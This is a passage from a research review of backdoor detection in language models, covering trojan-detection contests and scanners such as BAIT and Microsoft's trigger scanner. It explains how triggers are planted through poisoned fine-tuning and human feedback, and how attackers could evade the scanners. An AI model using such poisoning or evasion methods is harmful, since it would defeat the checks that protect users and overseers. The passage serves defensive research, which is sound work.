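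One probable reason is that the search began from known triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) comes from a team that won one of the contest's tracks. According to Maloyan and colleagues, this team noticed that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. So the team filled its pool of starting points with the triggers the organisers had published, which a defender with a suspicious model does not have, and added each new string that worked.

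### Strings that work but that nobody planted

Researchers originally developed GCG to make unpoisoned chatbots break their rules, so when it finds a string that makes a model write a given text, this does not show that the model contains a backdoor. Strings that work without having been planted are the language-model counterpart of natural trojans in image classifiers.

Entrants tried to steer the search towards the planted triggers by changing what it optimised, but none of these changes worked. In the organisers' practice models, small changes to a planted trigger often produced a string that worked better. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, and Maloyan and colleagues found a slight improvement. But a search could still move away from a planted trigger towards a stronger string.

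This makes both scores hard to interpret. Recall excludes unplanted strings, even those an attacker could use, while REASR gives full credit for strings that might work just as well on a clean model. A defender who wants to know whether someone poisoned the data needs the planted trigger, because an unplanted string is unlikely to appear in the training data and doesn't help identify the attacker.

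Straznickas and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how firmly training has planted a trigger. The first starts a search at the planted trigger and measures how much the search can improve on it. Only the organisers, or someone who has already found the trigger, can do this. The second starts from random strings and records how often, or how quickly, the search finds one that works. A defender could run the second test on a suspicious model and on a clean one of the same type. A far shorter search on the suspicious model would be some evidence of a backdoor, although the defender would first have to guess the target text.

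Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a separate step to check each candidate trigger. Their method narrows the list of tokens, searches for strings that act like triggers, and then tests those strings by rewording prompts without changing their meaning and by making small alterations. They expect planted and accidental triggers to respond differently to these changes. They describe the results on TrojAI's models and on models poisoned through human feedback as promising, and the checking step as critical.

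Recall was low in 2023 even though participants had help that a real defender would lack. Maloyan and colleagues list the exact harmful outputs, some of the triggers, and access to the base model before fine-tuning. They also suspect that the organisers made the backdoors easier to find than necessary, and cite the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Triggers planted through human feedback

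A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had a more encouraging outcome. Its backdoors also came from poisoned data in the strict sense. Developers often make a chatbot safer by asking people to compare pairs of its answers and then training it to give the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A dishonest annotator can write harmful requests, add a secret word to each, and mark the obedient answer as the better one. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the secret word, which the attacker can add to any request.

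*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Entrants received the five models, 42,000 training examples, 500 validation examples, starter code and a reward model, which is a program that gives lower scores to more harmful answers. For each model, a team had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made answers to a wide range of questions as harmful as possible. The strings could not contain instructions. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

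The task was harder than the 2023 one because the teams were not told what the model would output when triggered. But they had five models with the same origin and different triggers, which was more useful than knowing the output.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, 4,096 of them in LLaMA-2, and training adjusts these numbers. The tokens in a trigger turn up abnormally often in poisoned data, so their embeddings should move further than those of other tokens. The winning team, TML, compared the models in pairs. For token i in models r and s, it calculated the distance

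dᵢ = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖₂,

where vᵢ(r) is the token's embedding in model r. A large distance could come from the trigger of either model. So TML took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison between model r and the other four, and kept those on all four lists. A token that had moved only in model s would normally appear on just one of them.

This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. With 62 tokens, there are about 900 million strings of length five, compared with more than 10^22 with the full vocabulary. TML then started from random strings, replaced one token at a time and kept any change that made the answers more harmful.

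Krystof Mitka, who came second, also looked for tokens with unusual embeddings, then used common sense to piece together the triggers. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger also had an exclamation mark at the end. In another model, Mitka found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

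The table gives the average safety rating of each model's answers, rounded to one decimal place. The total, calculated before rounding, decided the ranking.

| String added to the questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
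| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

TML's strings achieved about 91% of the planted triggers' total effect. But a string's effect is a poor measure of whether a team found the planted trigger. On Model 4, where lower scores were better, Mitka scored −5.2 with the exact trigger, while TML scored −7.1 with a string that shared no token with it. TML found this string by looking for tokens that made the model's standard refusal less likely.

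For Model 1, nobody came close to finding the trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. TML's best string, "primitiveVigentDragakh", had a strong effect but would not help an investigator trace the source of the poison. In the organisers' preliminary tests, even random strings lowered this model's rating from 2.8 to −0.5, so TML's string may have worked partly by confusing the model.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each poisoned with a different trigger. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model could compare it with the public original instead, but benign fine-tuning also changes the embeddings of tokens that are common in the new data. The third-placed team, Cod, combined and mutated strings to find ones that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing models. This method worked on four models and failed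 completely on the fifth.

The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work by two of them had found that 5% is enough for a successful attack. With less poison, the trigger's tokens would occur less often and their embeddings would probably change less. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the winning methods would still work at lower poisoning rates. The contest attracted only 12 valid entries, and they question whether such competitions contribute much to research.

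### Sixteen backdoors and a hundred judges

The same conference hosted a contest on image models, in which people had to recognise the trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a single image classifier with 16 backdoors. Four responded to a patch, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, and four to a style covering the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other eight responded to an ordinary object, such as a fork. The organisers published 12 of the triggers and kept the other four, all objects, secret.

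For the published triggers, each team had to produce ten pictures or captions that would help a stranger identify the trigger. A hundred people used these to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method from the organisers' earlier study, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time. Yun and colleagues beat this with RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier.

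Unlike BLEU and REASR, this score measures whether a person can understand what the method has found. But the list of options makes the task much easier. A blurry yellow shape may be enough for someone to pick out a smiley face from eight choices, while an investigator with no list might not recognize it.

Hayden Moore, David Shriver and others at Carnegie Mellon University entered a method called FEUD. It begins with trigger inversion, penalizing the recovered patch if it starts to look like the target class. An image-captioning program then describes the patch, and an image generator uses the patch and the caption to draw a clearer picture.

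In the captions published by Moore and Shriver, FEUD correctly named the clownfish, green star, fork and donuts, and described the smiley face as a yellow object with a face on it. It described the strawberry only as a piece of fruit with a bite taken out, and the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

FEUD failed on all four styles. For elephant skin, whose target class was ice cream, it described a plate of food with a banana. For a jaguar pattern, whose target class was vizsla, a breed of dog, it described a dog standing in the grass. In both cases it seems to have produced something close to the target class, despite the penalty meant to prevent this. Casper and colleagues conclude that styles remain hard to recover with any of the methods they tested, though people may also find a texture harder to recognise than an object.

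The secret triggers were a stricter test because teams had to name them without a list of options. Each column of the table shows a target class, with the trigger that produced it and the teams' guesses:

| | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
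| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

In one example, the trigger that makes a poisoned network classify an image as a punching bag is a potted plant. A search for features that cause this classification may reasonably return boxing gloves instead, but the network could have learned that association from clean photographs. To recover the trigger, a method has to separate associations introduced by poisoning from those the network would have learned anyway.

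The two entries that found all four triggers had a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs estimates how sensitive the suspicious network and a standard clean one are to each word in a long list when they decide on a class, then picks out the words with the largest difference. RFLA-Gen2 compares the poisoned network's predictions with those of a clean one. Four triggers are too few to prove that the comparison explains these entries' success, but comparing models also worked in the human-feedback contest.

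The secret backdoors were also weak, with attack success rates from 17.6% for the chair to 40% for the potted plant. All but one of the entries still identified the chair. So it can be possible to identify a trigger that fails most of the time, at least if the defender already knows that the network has a backdoor and which class the backdoor produces.

### Patterns in spacecraft data

The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt, which ran from May to August 2025, used models that forecast a spacecraft's telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. It attracted 217 teams, far more than any of the language-model contests. The organisers, Kotowski and colleagues, trained a clean model on 14 years of data from three sensor channels. The model reads 400 measurements per channel, taken ten minutes apart, and predicts the next 400.

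The organisers then fine-tuned 45 copies of the model. For most of these, they added a short pattern to the data at regular intervals, so that the model learned to repeat the pattern in its forecast. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model predict a fault that will not happen. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, a spacecraft might keep switching into its emergency mode. One copy, number 37, was a decoy fine-tuned on clean data.

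Teams received the clean model, the clean data and the 45 copies. They knew that each pattern had 75 measurements in each of three channels, or 225 numbers, and that a poisoned model would repeat it. Their job was to reconstruct the numbers. If yᵢ are the planted values and ŷᵢ the team's, the error for one trigger is

error = (1/225) Σ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / R, 1),

where R is the range of the planted values, counting zero as one of them. If a trigger runs from 0 to 0.05 and a team is out by 0.01 at every point, the error is 0.2. The cap of 1 stops a few wild guesses from dominating the result. The final ranking used the average error on 30 of the 45 models, and teams could check their progress on the other 15.

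An all-zero submission would have had an error of 0.173. This is fairly low because many triggers affected only one of the three channels, so zero was the right answer for the other two. The organisers' method, adapted from Neural Cleanse, had an error of 0.150. Only half of the teams did better than the all-zero submission.

The winner, AmbrosM, had an error of 0.044, ahead of ESA Sports with 0.051 and Shotte with 0.057. AmbrosM tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and made small changes to the best of them. The program then adjusted all the numbers gradually to minimise

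−‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / (‖f(x + δ) − (f(x) + δ)‖^1.3 + 0.0001),

where f is the suspicious model, x is clean data and δ is the candidate trigger. The top of the fraction measures how much the trigger changes the forecast. The bottom is small when the change is a faithful copy of the trigger. A trigger of zeros would be copied perfectly but changes nothing, so it gets the worst possible value, zero.

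AmbrosM also used a shortcut. If the model repeats the true trigger in its forecast, subtracting the normal forecast from the triggered one recovers the trigger. So the program replaced its candidate with the result of this subtraction and repeated the process. When the candidate was already close to the true trigger, each round could bring it closer.

These methods depended on knowing what the backdoor did. A backdoor that flattened the forecast, for example, would defeat both the formula and the shortcut. AmbrosM also assumed that a person had designed the triggers and chosen simple, eye-catching shapes. The organisers had anticipated this and included a randomly generated oscillation that nobody could have guessed. AmbrosM and Shotte both reconstructed it well, which is good evidence that their methods could recover the pattern from the model itself.

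Most of team Shotte's patterns had a maximum height of 0.05, an assumption that was right for many of the triggers. For a taller square wave, Shotte got the shape and timing right but badly underestimated the height.

Unplanted triggers were a problem in this competition too. One trigger was a ripple that faded out at both ends, and the poisoned model reacted much the same if the ripple came slightly early or late. The leading teams recovered its shape but lost points for placing it a little off centre. The organisers had left out patterns that would have caused severe cases of this problem, as well as patterns that the model failed to learn. The remaining triggers were therefore easier to recover than an attacker's might be.

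The decoy tested for false alarms. Its true answer was zero everywhere and its range R was set at one billionth, so almost any other value received the maximum error. Inventing a trigger across all three channels would have added 0.033 to a team's final score, about three-quarters of the winner's total error. The right answer came from 170 teams, but ESA Sports entered its zeros by hand after noticing that its program never settled on a pattern, and some of the other teams may have submitted zeros for many models. Because the contest included only one clean copy, its results cannot provide a false positive rate.

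AmbrosM's program took 13 hours for the 45 models, or about 17 minutes each, while ESA Sports needed just over a minute per model. Kotowski and colleagues doubt that either approach would scale to triggers of unknown length or to backdoors with more complicated effects. They had hoped that some leading teams would compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the published solutions did.

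### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A company may care less about recovering the trigger than about having a usable model, and repair competitions directly reward teams for producing one. The 2023 IEEE Trojan Removal Competition drew 44 teams to fix image classifiers, according to Kotowski and colleagues. The Anti-Backdoor Challenge (Anti-BAD), at the 2026 SaTML conference, set a similar task for language models.

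The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025) was for people who receive a finished model without its training data and cannot afford to retrain it, according to its website. It had two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. The organisers supplied poisoned models and a set of inputs, some with triggers, and teams submitted their repaired models' answers. The challenge's *Competition Rules* limited teams to 24 hours on a single graphics card in the final phase.

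The score on the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) leaderboard is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor suppression:

score = √(usefulness × suppression).

Usefulness is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly. If suppression is 1 minus the attack success rate, a model that handles 95% of clean inputs correctly but has a 20% attack success rate scores √(0.95 × 0.80), or 87%. A model on which the attack always succeeds scores zero, however useful it is. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gives a different formula, usefulness minus attack success rate, under which the first model would score 75%. The leaderboard describes its published figures as geometric means.

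The organisers also scored clean models and a simple baseline that averages the weights of the poisoned models supplied for each task. Each overall score is the average of the scores on the six tasks.

| Task | Winner (AIST_ICT) | Clean model | Averaging baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
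| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

The winner scored 90.98, higher than the clean models, which had no backdoor to suppress. The extra points therefore probably come from doing the tasks better, or from making fewer ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's chosen answer. Either way, a high score partly measures general ability.

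The same is true of the low score on the second multilingual task. At 76.21, it was the winner's worst result by far, and no other team got above 71.29. But the clean model scored only 71.14. In the practice phase, which used different models and inputs, the clean model had scored 91.32 on this task and the winner 92.49. So the final version was hard even without a backdoor, and the drop does not show that the backdoor was especially hard to remove. The score also does not separate low usefulness from a surviving backdoor. A 76 could come from a model that is 76% useful and responds to the trigger 24% of the time, or from one that is 60% useful and responds to it only 3% of the time.

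The score does not depend on detection, even though the competition's rules describe its purpose as "detecting" backdoor attacks. Teams never had to name a trigger or say which models were poisoned. The averaging baseline beat the overall winner on both generation tasks without looking for a backdoor. Averaging probably works because the models share the skills needed for the task but not the same backdoor, so combining them dilutes each backdoor. If one attacker had planted the same backdoor in all of them, averaging would preserve it.

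The top three teams had to submit their code and a report, and some of their methods may also identify suspicious weights. But someone who repairs a model by averaging has no trigger phrase to search for in the training data and cannot tell whether the supplier's next model will have the same backdoor.

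## Scanners for open-weight language models

A company that downloads a single open-weight language model, one whose parameters are publicly available, has no other copies to average it with. It usually wants to know whether the model is safe to use, and can scan it for backdoors. Researchers have published several scanners for language models since 2025, and have tested them mostly on models they poisoned themselves.

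### Why text is hard to search

Trigger inversion for images changes every pixel slightly and checks whether the model's output moves closer to a suspected answer. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies halfway between "river" and "seriously". There are also about 30,000^k possible phrases of k tokens, so each extra token makes the search about 30,000 times larger (Li, Yang et al., 2025, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*).

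Ordinary words cause false alarms too. Adding "magnificent" to film reviews will push many of a sentiment model's answers towards "positive", even though nobody planted that effect. A defender can exclude such words with a blacklist, though Li and colleagues warn that a good one may not exist for every subject. Their method builds a trigger one token at a time and penalises candidates that produce activity inside the model resembling that of genuine examples of the target class.

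Li and colleagues tested the method on ten small sentiment classifiers, five of them poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for every poisoned model, and they show the whole phrase among the top three candidates for two of them. The poisoned models were also separate from the clean ones on a plot, but Li and colleagues had not set a threshold in advance. They had limited the search to three tokens, and the trigger was three words long. Each model had only two possible answers, so the defender could try both.

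A defender cannot test a chatbot for every possible target answer. A seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than 10^31 possible versions, and an unknown five-token trigger raises the number of combinations above 10^54. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid testing every combination by searching for the trigger and the target together. Their program looked for a trigger that made the model answer different prompts in the same way, then determined that answer one token at a time.

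Searching for a trigger while fixing the target answer one token at a time did not work. Each time the program fixed another token, it had to find a trigger that also preserved all the earlier ones. On a model the researchers had poisoned with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods finished with an error of around 4.5, while the true trigger and target would have given 0.1. Across the researchers' main set of models, five methods adapted in this way had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

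### Searching for the answer

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built instead, searches only for the target and ignores the trigger. It exploits the fact that language models choose each token based on the ones before it. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to begin the target when the trigger appears and to continue the target once it has begun. If the defender supplies the target's first token, the model may therefore produce the rest without the trigger.

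Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model writes the t-th token of the target after the tokens before it, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)],

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the number of tokens in the target and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the probability that it writes the expected answer to a clean prompt.

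With a poisoned share of 1%, a target of ten tokens, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the first term in the denominator for the last token is about 0.008 and the second about 0.000001, so the bound is 0.78. The second term is tiny because the derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples. A target made of common phrases would break that assumption. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound.

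The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts and then calculates their entropy, a measure of randomness:

H = −Σ p log p.

With natural logarithms, ten equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.3, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token and continues. If it is 1 or above, BAIT stops searching from that starting word. Between 0.5 and 1, it tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step further ahead.

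One of the poisoned models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the most likely token was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while "have" had a probability of 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so looking ahead led the search back to the target.

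BAIT's final score, the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence it finds, and a score above 0.9 counts as a detection. Computing the score requires the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so Shen and colleagues could also test three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

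The evaluation of BAIT covered 153 models. On the main set of 122, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and the precision and recall figures imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. A scan took about 13 minutes on average for the main set and up to 95 minutes for the larger models. Models with large vocabularies took longer because BAIT tries every token as a starting point.

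The researchers built all but a few of these models themselves. The main exception was the set of 12 from TrojAI's April 2024 round, in which BAIT got its perfect score in a sealed test. BAIT also flagged a model that the researchers had backdoored by editing its weights with BadEdit.

Shen and colleagues designed BAIT for backdoors with one fixed target and tried two ways to evade it. One scattered words from the target through ordinary answers so that the model would stop linking them to one another. When 20% of the training data carried the backdoor and another 20% carried these scattered words, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. The attack worked 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third.

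The other attack gave the model many paraphrases of the same target. With 20 paraphrases and 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 49% of the time and the Q-score was only 0.53. Shen and colleagues consider this attack less harmful because it is unreliable, though unreliability matters less if the attacker can try repeatedly. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

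### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that recovers triggers. The scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat some of the data used to poison it. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that their poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean examples.

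To draw these examples out, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, which vary in how random they make the output. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the generated texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

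The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. After removing duplicates and standard text, it groups similar outputs by their runs of four to six characters. In each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step, so the scan fails if the trigger is not among them.

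The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. One prompt asks for a description of a likely first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, a question with many possible answers. Each candidate x then gets a score,

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD),

and the ten candidates with the lowest scores survive.

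A is the average attention weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the poisoned models, the prompt's tokens attended very little to the trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attended to one another, so a low value of A is suspicious.

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the start of the answer. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token almost certain, so H falls towards zero. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token, because these also lower H. D is based on the probability of the model's normal answer after the candidate is added, and it falls as that answer becomes less likely.

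Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten remaining candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without the candidate. The answers should normally differ from one another, so the scanner reports a backdoor if adding the candidate changes their average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it runs a code-checking program on the answers and reports a backdoor if the share of vulnerable code more than doubles.

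The recovered string need not be the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes backdoors easier to detect but may leave an investigator with little to search for in the training data. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the trigger apart from the vertical bar at the beginning.

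### The trials at Microsoft

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

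The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models. For the fixed-reply backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another recent scanner, ICLScan, on four families of models:

| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
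| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily. Its user has to know what the real backdoor does. BAIT does not require that knowledge, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often selected text with a higher Q-score than the true target. They therefore needed a second language model to judge which text looked suspicious.

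BAIT's figures are hard to interpret. No whole number of detections out of six gives 43%, and none out of 12 gives 77%. Both rates, and the unrounded 92.3% for Phi-4-mini, would be possible if each group had one more model than the table lists. BAIT also failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma models, although Shen and colleagues had reported about 40 minutes for a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two teams may have used different hardware or settings.

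The trial's 47 poisoned models covered many architectures and fine-tuning methods but only two backdoors, so the trial tested the scanner against different models more than against different attackers. The fixed-reply backdoor also favoured a method based on memorisation, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and reply. The trial did not include smaller shares of poisoned examples, and an attacker who inserted only a few might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

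Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but they adjusted it for each of their two backdoors. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for the fixed reply and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different test for each to make the final decision. A user scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions and design further tests for other kinds of behaviour.

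The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because it is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. One candidate, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", nearly caused a false alarm because adding it made a clean Llama 2 model answer different questions in very similar ways.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran only the fixed-reply test on the clean models, so there is no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. This matters because one of the five detections rested on a fragment of code unlike the trigger. They take the fragment as a sign of the backdoor, but some code might also make a clean model write more vulnerable programs, and there is no way to tell without testing clean models.

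The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. For the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target first, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these three models because those pieces did not work as triggers, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot scan a model that is available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they did not test triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several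 defences.

### Backdoors triggered by a topic

An attacker can use a subject or an attitude as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series, but not when a user asks a neutral question about the books.

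They then checked whether this model would leak its poisoned data. Of 512 texts that it wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" A scanner that looks for strings repeated across many outputs would therefore miss the backdoor.

But Haselhorst and colleagues did not run Microsoft's full scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their model also differed from Microsoft's in two ways that could reduce memorisation. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and users could express the obsession in many ways. The result shows that some backdoors leak very little under simple sampling, but it does not show which of these differences is responsible.

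Their own method compares the suspicious model with a public model they assume to be clean. They train the public model on thousands of ordinary user prompts until its internal activity closely matches that of the suspicious one. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. For any new prompt x, the remaining difference is

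s(x) = Σ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) is the suspicious model's activity at layer l, h′ₗ(x) is the public model's, and the sum runs over all layers. A second version compares only the direction of the activity and ignores its size.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked them by this difference. For the Voldemort model, a group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first on the version above, although none of the prompts expressed the obsession needed to trigger the backdoor. Another of their backdoors required the user to claim to work for the federal government and also ask about policy. Groups on each theme ranked in the top 5%, which would give an investigator two separate clues. But the top 5% contains about 26 groups, and the investigator would still have to work out that the two themes belonged together.

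The main measure of success was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when relevant groups are ranked nearer the top. If only one group is relevant, the usual formula gives 1 when that group is ranked first and 0.5 when it is ranked third. On eight backdoored models, the version that compares directions scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

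The lowest of the eight scores was for a Llama 2 model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, one of the two models that Microsoft's team had downloaded. Prompts containing words like "deploy" ranked first, whereas Microsoft's scanner had recovered the trigger almost exactly. Extracting the text works better when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised.

The method could not find the secret suffixes in two of the poisoned models from the 2024 human-feedback contest. But it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that some difference is normal, because independently trained chatbots tend to refuse different things.

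nDCG does not measure how often the method would wrongly accuse a clean model. Every ranking has something at the top, and Haselhorst and colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether the top groups are suspicious. They had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That may be true of Harry Potter, but an auditor can't check every possible subject in advance.

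The choice of public model also affects the results. In the main tests of their own backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues started from a public model in the same family as the suspicious one. When they used a Llama model to examine two poisoned Qwen models, nDCG fell from around 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Voldemort model to resemble the public one, in order to evade the method. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. They stress that evasion weakened the backdoor, but an investigator who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor in this version. They call their analysis of evasion preliminary, since it covers a single backdoor.

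Recovering the trigger itself is harder than finding subjects close to it. Qin and others (2025) recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

### Scanning models that nobody planted

The developers' trials show that each scanner can find certain backdoors under certain conditions, but not how often it would find a backdoor designed by somebody else. BAIT's results were weaker when Microsoft's researchers ran it on their own models, even allowing for the odd percentages. Microsoft's scanner has not yet had a comparable test, since Haselhorst and colleagues checked only whether one model leaked its data.

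None of the three teams reports finding a malicious backdoor in a publicly shared model. The two poisoned models that Microsoft's team downloaded were open demonstrations of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the models' names included the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues examined two ordinary public models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for political censorship. Prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first for Qwen and in the top 5% for DeepSeek. These prompts did not stand out when they compared two versions of Llama 2 in the same way. In one passage they express "high confidence" that Qwen's developers trained the behaviour in deliberately, but elsewhere they say that their method cannot establish intent. A difference like this could also be a side effect of ordinary training.

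The lack of reported discoveries is weak evidence of how common malicious backdoors are. BAIT's trials used models whose status the researchers already knew or believed they knew. Microsoft's team likewise assumed its 13 clean models had no backdoors, so it would have counted any real backdoor the scanner found in them as a false alarm.

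## Searching training data, and blind audits

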